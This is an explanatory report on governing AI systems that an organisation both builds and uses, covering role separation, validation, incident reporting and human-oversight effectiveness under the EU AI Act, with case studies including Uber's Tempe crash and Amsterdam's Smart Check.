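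### What professionals reported in interviews

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that such pressures are real. The researchers held one-hour structured interviews with 15 professionals in AI-related jobs in Ireland and the UK, whom they recruited through their own networks. Seven worked for companies that sell software as an online service. By job, six worked in IT infrastructure or cyber security, three in data analytics, and none as a machine learning engineer.

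Participants described pressure on employees to assess systems so that they would pass the company's compliance process. Bonuses often depended on company objectives such as certification, which could reward people for doing the bare minimum or even lying. Six participants mentioned a conflict between fairness and profit. A senior data analyst explained that leadership chose between versions of a model mainly for financial reasons, even when analysts had spotted bias. Some who had noticed bias felt unable to act because managers had dismissed such concerns before or seemed likely to. Eleven of the 15 participants reported trouble keeping documentation up to date, a problem directly relevant to writing instructions when no customer is waiting for them.

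The study is small, and McCormack and colleagues did not compare companies that use their own systems with companies that buy them, so it can't show that the pressure is worse in combined-role organisations. The certification that participants discussed was largely for ISO 27001, an information security standard, and not for conformity with the AI Act. Participants also doubted outside auditors, who depend on the audited company for their fee and sometimes discussed their findings with it before writing the official report. Only two participants raised financial pressure on auditors, but they were right that an outside checker can also have a conflict of interest.

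### The case for a single organisation

The same interviews also support the opposite case. Ten of the 15 participants said they had to rely on "blind faith" in the compliance of third parties, and some felt that even a site visit could not confirm this compliance. Four suspected data vendors of faking people's consent. Participants also disagreed about who was responsible when several firms had contributed to a system. A vendor can keep quiet about a known weakness to protect a sale, and the vendor and buyer can blame each other after an accident.

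A combined-role organisation avoids much of this. It has the logs, the model and the users, and no supplier can refuse to show it the test results. It can probably also repair faults faster, because it does not have to reproduce them from partial data or fit the repair into a release for forty customers, but the interviews did not measure repair times.

The argument is weaker when people in the organisation don't talk to each other. Ten participants complained of departments working in isolation, and compliance teams often had little contact with operations. Some staff had to chase colleagues to learn what a data field meant. A hospital whose developers sit in another building and never meet the night staff may know less about its own alert than a vendor with a good support line. One participant said that a client with a clear view of the provider's system can ask for changes or extra points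 of human review. Such requests can improve a system, but an in-house team has no outside client to make them and needs another source of pressure.

### One missed case of sepsis

An invented case illustrates the two arguments. A 70-year-old man arrives in the emergency department at nine in the evening, confused and with a slightly raised pulse. The alert has no blood results for him yet and gives him a low score, so he waits. By one in the morning he is in septic shock. He spends nine days in intensive care and survives.

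This would probably count as a serious incident. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance includes life-threatening illness and covers harm that an AI output causes indirectly, through a human decision. In one of the draft's examples, staff miss a patient's condition because a system wrongly classified the patient as low risk.

If the hospital bought the alert, someone on the ward must first suspect the score. The hospital then informs the vendor and the authorities. It can switch the alert off that morning without giving up a project of its own. The vendor doesn't have the patient's record, so the hospital's data protection staff must approve an extract. After two weeks the vendor finds that the model treats missing blood results as normal. It replies that the instructions told users to wait for the results, and the hospital replies that this instruction was on page 40.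 The argument may delay the repair by weeks. But by then the vendor has its own duty to report under the device rules, and the authorities can compare written accounts from both sides. Once the vendor accepts that the fault is in its model, it must also warn its other customers.

If the hospital built the alert, someone on the ward must still suspect the score, but the developers may also notice a fault by comparing old scores with final diagnoses. A vendor can seldom do this without the hospital's help. A nurse mentions the case at the morning meeting, and a developer finds the fault within an hour. The developer then searches the past year's records, finds six more patients with the same pattern, and has a corrected model ready by evening.

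Her speed creates a legal problem. Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73(6) forbids it to alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The draft guidance mentions replacing the components involved, overwriting data sets and changing log files. Installing the new model over the old one that evening could destroy the evidence, even if the hospital doubts that Article 73 covers an in-house system. If the correction is also a substantial modification, the same team may carry out the new conformity assessment.

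Someone then has to decide whether the alert contributed to the harm. The department was full that night, so the head of the project could blame the delay on crowding and would be partly right. Article 26(5) still requires a report if the alert contributed. But no vendor is waiting for an answer, so if the project head classes the case as a staffing problem, the seven patients may be recorded only in the developer's notes.

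In this example, the hospital that built its alert finds the cause about two weeks sooner, which could save the next patient, but the hospital that bought one is more likely to produce a record that outsiders can question. The first hospital could have both advantages if someone who does not answer to the project head could insist on the report.

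## Separating the building side from the using side

An organisation that builds and uses the same system can recreate many of the lost checks by treating its developers as a supplier and its users as a customer. The AI Act does not require this, although Article 17 obliges the provider to set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff. The arrangement has six parts: two accountable owners, a written hand-over, an acceptance test, independent validation, an incident channel and a named person who can stop the system. US banks have used parts of it for years, and Uber adopted others after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Any of the six can become a formality, so it helps to know the signs in advance.

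### Two owners

One manager is responsible for how the system is built and another for how it is used. In the hypothetical hospital, these could be the head of data science and a senior emergency physician. The head of data science takes on the provider's duties, such as testing and documentation. The physician takes on the deployer's duties, which include choosing the overseers and deciding whether the department should keep using the alert. Their reporting lines should meet only at the chief executive, because a lower-level manager in charge of both would inherit the conflict of interest.

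The main drawback for the hospital is the time this takes the physician, perhaps half a day a week around the launch. Decisions also take longer, and the chief executive has to settle some arguments that one project head would have settled alone.

The separation becomes a formality when the hospital gives the using role to the doctor who championed the project. She may know the alert better than anyone on the ward, but she has as much at stake in its success as the developers do. It is a warning sign if the using owner has never refused or delayed anything, or has to ask the developers what the alert's worst weakness is.

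### A hand-over written for a stranger

The developers write the instructions for use as if for a hospital abroad that cannot contact them. Article 13 sets out the required content. An in-house team should also include what it knows informally, such as which blood results tend to arrive late and which faults it meant to fix but didn't.

The hospital can test the document by giving it to somebody who has not worked on the project and asking a few practical questions, such as what the alert does when a patient has no blood results yet. If the reader has to call a developer to answer, the document isn't finished. In the invented sepsis case, the question about missing blood results would have exposed the fault before launch.

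Writing the document might take a few weeks, and it needs an update for every new version of the model. Developers often skip the updates, so the first check is whether the document's version number matches that of the running model. Another bad sign is a limitations section that only tells staff to use their clinical judgement.

Neither side should be able to loosen an instruction alone. If the senior nurse can't manage the hourly review of the queue, the physician can ask for a longer interval, but both owners sign the change and record the reason.

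### An acceptance test that the users can fail

In a separated organisation, the using owner sets the thresholds that Article 9(8) requires before testing, sees the results and may refuse the system.

Suppose the physician requires the alert to catch at least 80% of sepsis cases. The number of past cases in the test then matters a lot. If the model's true rate is 82%, a test on 50 sepsis patients will usually give a result between about 71% and 93%, so passing is largely luck. With 400 patients, the range narrows to about 78% to 86%, which is still too wide to distinguish 82% from 80% reliably but would expose a model that catches only 70%. The physician should also ask how well the alert works for patients with few blood results, because a good average can hide poor performance in that group. Finding out whether the nurses notice the alert's mistakes needs a separate test with errors planted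 on purpose.

Testing an in-house system before launch takes staff time and delays the launch. If the system fails, the organisation faces a larger loss, because it has to repair or scrap something it has already paid for. Managers who can't accept that possibility will be tempted to adjust the pass threshold instead of the model. An inspector can detect this by comparing the date the thresholds were set with the date of the results. If ten in-house systems in a row have passed at the first attempt, probably nobody in the organisation is able to fail one, though a single first-attempt pass isn't evidence of this.

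### Independent validation

Users can judge whether a system suits their work, but few can examine its training data or code. That job belongs to independent validators, who did not build the system and do not answer to those who did. They test it to find the conditions under which it fails. The hospital might ask statisticians from a university, and the grid operator could borrow protection engineers from another network. A hospital that relies on the in-house exemption should have the validators test the model on its premises. This should not count as transferring the device to another legal entity, but sending them a copy for use in their own hospital might.

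Bank supervisors in the United States have long asked for this separation. Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan or how much capital to hold, and they build many of these models themselves. In 2000, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on validating models. In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued broader guidance, usually called SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

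The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) centres on "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people criticise a model and can get it changed. They need incentives, competence and influence. The incentive is stronger when they are separate from the developers and when finding faults doesn't reduce their pay. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. The hospital's university statisticians might have plenty of skill and independence but no influence if nobody has to act on their report.

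The Federal Reserve and OCC also said that a bank should not leave criticism of a model to its users, because they tend to question the parts that affect their own results and seldom complain about an error in their favour. Recruiters have little reason to criticise a tool that saves them hours of reading, especially since they never meet the good candidates it ranked too low. Nurses would complain sooner, but probably more about false alarms than about the patients the alert missed.

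On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, and the people who challenge a model still need expertise, standing and enough independence to stay objective. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model, it can use it before validation, but it should then tell users about the limitations and consider restricting the model or monitoring it more closely.

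In other respects the supervisors have loosened their approach. They expect the new guidance to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, according to the bulletin that issued it, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They can still act when poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, on which the supervisors plan to ask for public comment.

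The OCC partly filled that gap in November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners. In it, the OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. According to Newsroom America, the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation now depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk department. This is partly fair, since a separate department can still produce worthless reports. But an outsider can check reporting lines on an organisation chart much more easily than they can judge rigour, and SR 26-2 still lists the differing incentives of developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest. A hospital would do well to aim for both rigorous review and separate reporting lines. The supervisors based the revision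 on their experience and industry feedback, not on a comparison of banks with and without independent validation. Banking therefore offers a worked-out method, but no figure for how many bad models it stops.

Validation takes weeks of a specialist's time, and some of the work must be repeated after large changes to the model. It has become a formality if the validators only rerun the developers' tests on the developers' data. The best single check of whether validation is more than a formality is to count the findings that changed the model, restricted its use or postponed its launch.

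### An incident channel around the developers

A nurse who suspects a fault in the alert should be able to report it to someone outside the project, such as the hospital's patient safety office. The office dates the report, because the 15-day reporting period may already have started, and sends the case to the developers for analysis. But the office, not the project head, decides how to classify the case and whether to inform the authorities. In the invented example of the man with septic shock, the project head could then not close the matter as a staffing problem.

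The EU's whistleblower directive already requires most employers with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, and Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. This channel is a poor substitute, because a nurse with a vague suspicion about a score is unlikely to think of herself as a whistleblower, and a missed case may not break any law.

The safety office needs someone who can get and read the system's logs without going through the developers, and many hospitals would have to train or hire that person. The office will also spend time on reports that turn out not to reveal a problem. The reporting channel fails without anyone noticing if the office forwards every report to the developers and copies their verdict into the file. An alert that scores tens of thousands of patients a year will make mistakes, so a year without a report probably means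 that staff have given up reporting or never knew where to report.

### Someone who can stop the system

On every shift, one named person can switch the system off without asking the developers and without first proving a fault. In the hospital this could be the senior nurse. Both owners must agree to restart the system, and the developers keep the stopped version and its logs in case investigators need them. Stopping is easier than restarting because a patient could die if the stop is delayed, which is worse than giving the emergency department some hours of unnecessary extra work. The grid operator can't copy this rule directly, because its component protects the lines. Its engineers might switch the component to a simpler, more cautious setting instead.

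The main expense is keeping staff able to work without the system. If the employer's recruiters have not read an unsorted pile of CVs for two years, they will struggle to do it during a hiring round. Switching the system off for practice twice a year shows how long the change takes and whether the department can cope. If managers keep postponing the practice because the department couldn't manage without the system, then nobody can stop it, even the person listed as having the authority to do so.

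### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, developed the driving software, ran the test cars and employed the people who supervised them. On the evening of 18 March 2018 one of its cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

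The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. Its developers had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The developers had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms and give the operator time to take over. After that second it still did not brake hard, because by then braking could only have made the crash less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other.

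The operator was the last safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

People on the using side knew that pedestrians might jaywalk, a danger the software did not account for. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that moved into the road, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers during tests. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. If the trainers had written an acceptance test for the software, it would very likely have included a jaywalker.

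In the autumn of 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A new tablet made it easier to log events, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The cut may also have weakened Uber's incident reporting. The company encouraged operators to report each other's violations, and it usually looked at the videos from inside the cars only after such a report. An operator who drove alone had no colleague beside her to notice that she was using a phone. Managers knew that some operators broke the phone rule, because videos had shown 18 of them doing so between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's videos.

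Operators could take control of a single car, but no one had the separate job of judging whether the tests should continue. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees and no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, and so had to judge the safety of their own operation. This person lacked experience in safety management.

Uber halted its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor ordered a suspension a week later. When tests resumed in Pittsburgh that December, each car again had two people, and a camera alerted a supervisor if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. Uber had also created a safety department independent of the developers and let any employee ask to suspend testing. It made these changes in nine months, but expected a complete safety management system, with formal procedures for finding and controlling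 risks across the organisation, to take four to five years.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, the developers of a sepsis model worked much more closely with its future users. The model, Sepsis Watch, estimates every hour how likely a patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, the developers used data from 42,000 hospital stays. While they were still working on the model, a team of clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the steps that emergency department staff would follow.

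Duke put the system into routine care. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a later review, reports that the system was available 99.34% of the time in a six-month pilot and identified about seven high-risk patients a day. It also says the system improved adherence to the recommended treatment steps. But the percentages the review quotes appear to describe the period before the launch, so they can't be used to measure the improvement.

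Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) wrote the main account of the project, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Most of them worked at Duke. That is normal for a hospital project, and they know the system best, but it means that supplier and customer wrote the review together. Researchers later tested the model on patients from four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health. This test is closer to independent validation of the predictions, though it can't show whether Duke's own patients fared better.

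Duke's experience is a good argument against separating builders and users too strictly. A nurse on the design team can point out an unworkable step before anyone codes it. A hospital can keep that advantage while leaving the acceptance decision to a department head who was not on the team. It should also decide who may switch the whole system off, because clinicians can disregard a score for one patient, but a joint team has no outsider who would naturally step in to stop the project.

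### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government developed Smart Check in-house from 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and reported on it in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it used 15 characteristics of each applicant.

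Amsterdam's enforcement staff used the output, and the documented human checks looked thorough. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, one employee reviews each flagged application, a second investigates it, and a third, from another department, makes the decision. Staff also received training and work instructions on automation bias.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check before the pilot. The Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 people that included benefit recipients, did not. It persuaded the developers to drop some variables, such as age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. The council had no power to block the project, and the city continued with it.

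Two months later, the first test showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. After the developers changed the weights in the training data, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The city then ran a live pilot in 2023, in which the model had to treat groups without bias and find problem applications better than caseworkers did. After nearly 1,600 real applications, it had failed on both criteria. It was no better than the caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, it flagged more people instead of fewer, and the bias had returned in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

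Members of the project still believed in it, and its manager spoke of another 12 months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, had different incentives from the project team and the authority to end the pilot, which he did in November 2023. He later said he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

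The approvals cost money and did not predict the result. The city put its own spending at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the Deloitte contract. The journalists later found that the model also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without, a bias the city had not checked for. This is a good reason to let validators choose some of their own tests. The register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still lists its ability to assess applications better than staff as an advantage.

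The process was still unfair after Amsterdam stopped the model, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's case is much less well documented. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project, and Amazon does not appear to have published its own account. The company's machine-learning specialists began building the tool in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

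Amazon edited its hiring tool to treat certain terms related to women as neutral. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company had given up on the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways. Arab News, which carried Dastin's story, also mentions that the results were almost random. An unfair tool is easier to abandon if it is useless than if it saves money, so Amazon's decision may be weak evidence about its safeguards.

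The intended users were recruiters, but it is unclear how much they relied on the scores or whether someone outside the development team forced the decision to stop.

### What four chosen cases can show

These four projects are well known because one caused a death, two ended in public embarrassment and one was written up by the hospital that ran it. Organisations that built a decent tool or kept a bad one without attracting attention seldom leave documents like these. The cases therefore can't show how often combined-role organisations fail, or whether they fail more often than organisations that buy their systems.

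These cases show that a company with more than 1,000 employees can test cars on public roads without a dedicated safety manager, and that a model can receive several approvals and then fail a live test. The Amsterdam case also shows that a public body can set criteria for a project and stop it when it doesn't meet them.

Separation may not explain why Amsterdam's case turned out differently from Uber's, because Groot Wassink had months to decide and the operator in Tempe had seconds. Uber's reforms don't isolate the effect of separation either. Along with creating the new safety department, the company changed its software, cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour and kept to a one-mile loop, and any of these changes could have prevented another death. Measuring the effect of separation would require comparing many similar organisations, such as hospitals with their own sepsis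 alerts, that count missed cases in the same way.

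## Specifying what the overseer must do

The AI Act requires effective human oversight, but Articles 14 and 26 do not specify what an overseer, such as an emergency nurse, should look at, how often, or when to step in. An organisation that builds its own system has to write these instructions itself. It also has to check whether the oversight reduces errors, because a reviewer who often changes correct outputs can leave more errors than the system made alone.

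### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer can do this only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means the overseer can change what the system does or what happens as a result. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks this power, as does a committee whose advice others can ignore. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).

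Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. A nurse lacks this access if they see a low sepsis score but don't know that the blood results are missing.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind would wander. Reminding the overseer to concentrate won't fix this, because the employer has designed a job that people can't do.

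An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. A recruiter may have to find the best candidates and also watch for unfairness. These two duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the risk, so a hospital can't fairly blame a nurse for missing an error if it gave her no time to look. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because the requirements differ between, say, a factory robot and an admissions tool. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding what oversight lacks than for certifying that it works.

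### Writing the task down

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a framework and a template for this. They separate the task layer, which is the work that the AI does or supports, from the oversight layer, which consists of the people who monitor that work and intervene in it. They argue that the oversight layer often needs at least three parts:

- Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. In the invented hospital, this is the nurse's job.
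- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to retraining or redesign. A recruiter who sees one ranking can't tell whether the tool ranks women lower in general, but somebody with six months of rankings can.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The hospital's patient safety office could do this.

At each level, the overseer goes through the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. A usable job description specifies each step. For the senior nurse in the emergency department, it might read as follows:

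1. Every hour, open the queue and look for patients with a low score who have no blood results or who look worse than their score suggests.
2. Check these patients' vital signs and speak to them or their relatives.
3. Move a patient up if you would have placed them higher without the score. You don't have to prove that the score is wrong.
4. Choose a reason from the short list on the screen. If the same problem appears three times in a shift, call the patient safety office. Switch the alert off if you no longer trust it.

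Gaube and colleagues also list the conditions for such instructions to work. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must be able to notice and interpret it. She must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment. A nurse alone with thirty patients at night, for example, cannot feasibly follow the instruction to speak to them.

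Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of two formally appointed overseers would take responsibility. These trials tested whether the template was practical but did not measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards.

### Taking part in every decision or watching from outside

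People often describe an overseer as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the difference by what happens if the person does nothing. If a human in the loop does nothing, no decision comes out, as when a computer acts only after someone approves. A human on the loop can change the course of a process that otherwise runs by default, for example by vetoing a computer's action within thirty seconds.

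At the employer, nobody receives an invitation until a recruiter decides. The grid operator's engineers likewise accept or reject each proposal before it takes effect. The hospital's alert moves patients up the queue automatically, so the nurse's role is to stop it when necessary.

An approval step doesn't guarantee oversight, because a person in the loop can click "approve" on every case without supervising anything. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for a person who is prepared and positioned to monitor the process and intervene, and they treat this as an on-the-loop role even when the same person also makes the decisions. Under this definition, the recruiter has two jobs, filling the vacancy and supervising the tool that helps to fill it. As remedies, Baum and Laux suggest that an independent person review patterns across many decisions, or that the system show the recruiter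 where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark. Article 14 does not use this vocabulary, so an authority may well accept the recruiter as the overseer without either remedy.

Baum and Laux also distinguish oversight by when it happens. Overseers can stop a particular output from taking effect if they watch live, but reviewing last week's logs only lets them improve later decisions. They can also set limits in advance, which suits the grid operator. If a line will overload within seconds, no engineer has time to check the proposal, but the engineers can specify beforehand that the component may never disconnect the line that feeds a hospital.

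An organisation can combine different oversight roles, depending on what is at stake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people approve the system as a whole, monitor its routine operation, and decide a case themselves only when it exceeds a certain value or concerns vulnerable people.

### When review reduces errors

Whether reviewing each case helps depends on three numbers. Suppose the system has only two possible outputs, such as "invite" and "reject", so that changing a wrong output always corrects it and changing a correct one always creates an error. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects (the catch rate), and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer changes (the false override rate).

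Without review, the share of wrong results is *e*. With review, two kinds of error remain. The overseer misses some of the system's errors, which leaves *e*(1 − *s*), and adds some of her own, which makes (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces the total only if

*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f* < *e*

which simplifies to

*s*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

The table covers 1,000 cases in which the overseer catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 5% of correct ones, so her ratio *s*/*f* is 12.

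| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors she corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Errors she misses | 40 | 8 |
| Correct outputs she wrongly changes | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 85 | 57 |
| Ratio *s*/*f* that she would need to exceed | 9 | 49 |

The same person with the same skill removes 15 errors from the weaker system's results but adds 37 to the better one's. She breaks even with a system that is wrong in about 7.7% of cases. To improve the results of the system that errs in 2% of cases, she would have to catch the same share of errors as before and wrongly change no more than about one in 80 correct outputs.

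If the system has more than two possible outputs, *s* must count only the changes that lead to the right answer. Both *s* and *f* will vary with the person, the time of day and the type of case. Organisations usually have some estimate of *e* from their own testing, but few will know *s* and *f* unless they measure them.

### Errors that do unequal harm

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If correcting one of the system's errors prevents harm *B* on average, and a wrong override causes harm *C*, review reduces total harm only if

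*s*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e* × *C*/*B*.

With the better system, the overseer makes 12 corrections and 49 wrong changes per 1,000 cases. Her review is still worthwhile if a correction prevents more than about four times the harm that a wrong change causes.

In the emergency department, this depends on the direction of the changes. Suppose that in all 12 corrections the nurse finds a patient with sepsis whom the alert had missed, and that all 49 wrong changes move patients up the queue unnecessarily. If each of those 49 patients takes ten minutes of extra attention, the hospital uses about eight hours of staff time to find 12 dangerously ill people, and other patients wait a little longer. But if some of the 49 are septic patients whom the nurse moved down, the review could do more harm than good. The hospital could therefore let nurses move patients up freely and have a doctor look at everyone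 they move down.

The employer faces a different problem, because most of the harm falls on outsiders. When the recruiter wrongly invites a weak applicant, she loses an hour and will remember it, but she never meets the good applicants she wrongly rejects. If she set *B* and *C* from experience, she would probably give too little weight to the rejected applicants.

### Why a more accurate system is harder to oversee

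As a system improves, the ratio that the overseer has to exceed rises from 9 when the system is wrong in 10% of cases to 99 when it is wrong in 1%. The overseer also gets less practice at spotting errors. A recruiter who reviews 50 outputs of a system that errs in 2% of cases will see one error on average, and may not recognise it.

A reliable system also makes automation bias especially likely, according to Sterz and colleagues, because it is rational to turn to other work when the output is nearly always right. That lowers the catch rate. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes how people who carry the responsibility want to contribute, underestimate the system's accuracy and trust human judgement more. These pressures raise the false override rate. The same overseer can show both tendencies in one shift, approving routine cases without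 checking them and overruling the system on the few that attract her attention.

An accurate system can still need oversight, because its errors may be concentrated in one group of cases. Suppose the sepsis alert makes 20 errors in 1,000 patients, and 12 of them concern the 40 patients who have no blood results yet. The alert is wrong for 30% of those 40, so the nurse needs a ratio of only 2.3, which she easily exceeds. Reviewing only these patients reduces the total from 20 errors to about 14, whereas reviewing all 1,000 raises it to 57. The calculation assumes that she judges patients without blood results as well as she judges the rest, which may be optimistic, since she lacks the results too.

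The error rate can also change, and someone has to monitor it to notice. If the laboratory replaces an instrument, an alert that was wrong in 2% of cases might be wrong in 20% the next morning.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers have doubted for years that people can provide the oversight that laws assume. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggests they cannot. It also warned that nominal human oversight gives governments a false sense of security and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm.

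There is also evidence of overseers noticing errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers who used a risk score to help screen reports of possible child maltreatment. The tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers passed on almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The workers had other information about each family and evidently used it.

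The broadest early summary, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. On this scale, 0.2 counts as a small difference and 0.5 as a medium one.

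The average combines two opposite effects. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one of the experiments, an AI that detected fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. By the formula above, participants needed a catch rate at least 2.7 times their false override rate to improve on that AI, and they did not reach that ratio. In a bird classification task from the same experiment, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%.

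That evidence predates most of today's systems. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor on generative AI, which AI agents compiled and will keep updating (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It drew on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and found the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, so better models have not removed the problem.

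The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other features of those experiments. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some extraction errors may remain.

Both analyses provide only indirect evidence about oversight. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 data, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which resembles an overseer's position. But the experiments measured average performance, and an overseer in a hospital or control room is there mainly to catch rare and serious errors. A loss of average accuracy could be worth accepting to prevent one blackout. The averages are more relevant to a CV tool that makes many small errors.

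### Automation bias and who must counter it

Automation bias can lead an overseer to fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission) or to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission). In 2017, the police in Durham, England, adopted a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool, according to the EDPS, which sees this as a classic case of the bias. Frequent agreement alone doesn't prove bias, because officers would also often agree with an accurate tool. How often they follow the tool when it is wrong would be better evidence.

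Article 14(4)(b) of the Act requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but Article 26(2), on the deployer's choice of overseers, doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training, working conditions and how staff are held accountable for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer also has a duty to raise awareness of the bias, as far as it controls the causes.

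One argument is that a provider cannot comply just by putting a warning about automation bias in the manual. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight, so on this view the measures have to reduce the bias in practice. The opposing argument is that the legislators wrote "remain aware" and could have required a reduction in bias instead.

A combined-role organisation can't benefit much from this dispute, because it controls both the interface and the staffing. But the team that builds the system and the team that uses it can still each leave the problem to the other. The written description of the overseer's task should therefore name the head of data science as responsible for the interface and the senior physician as responsible for workload and training.

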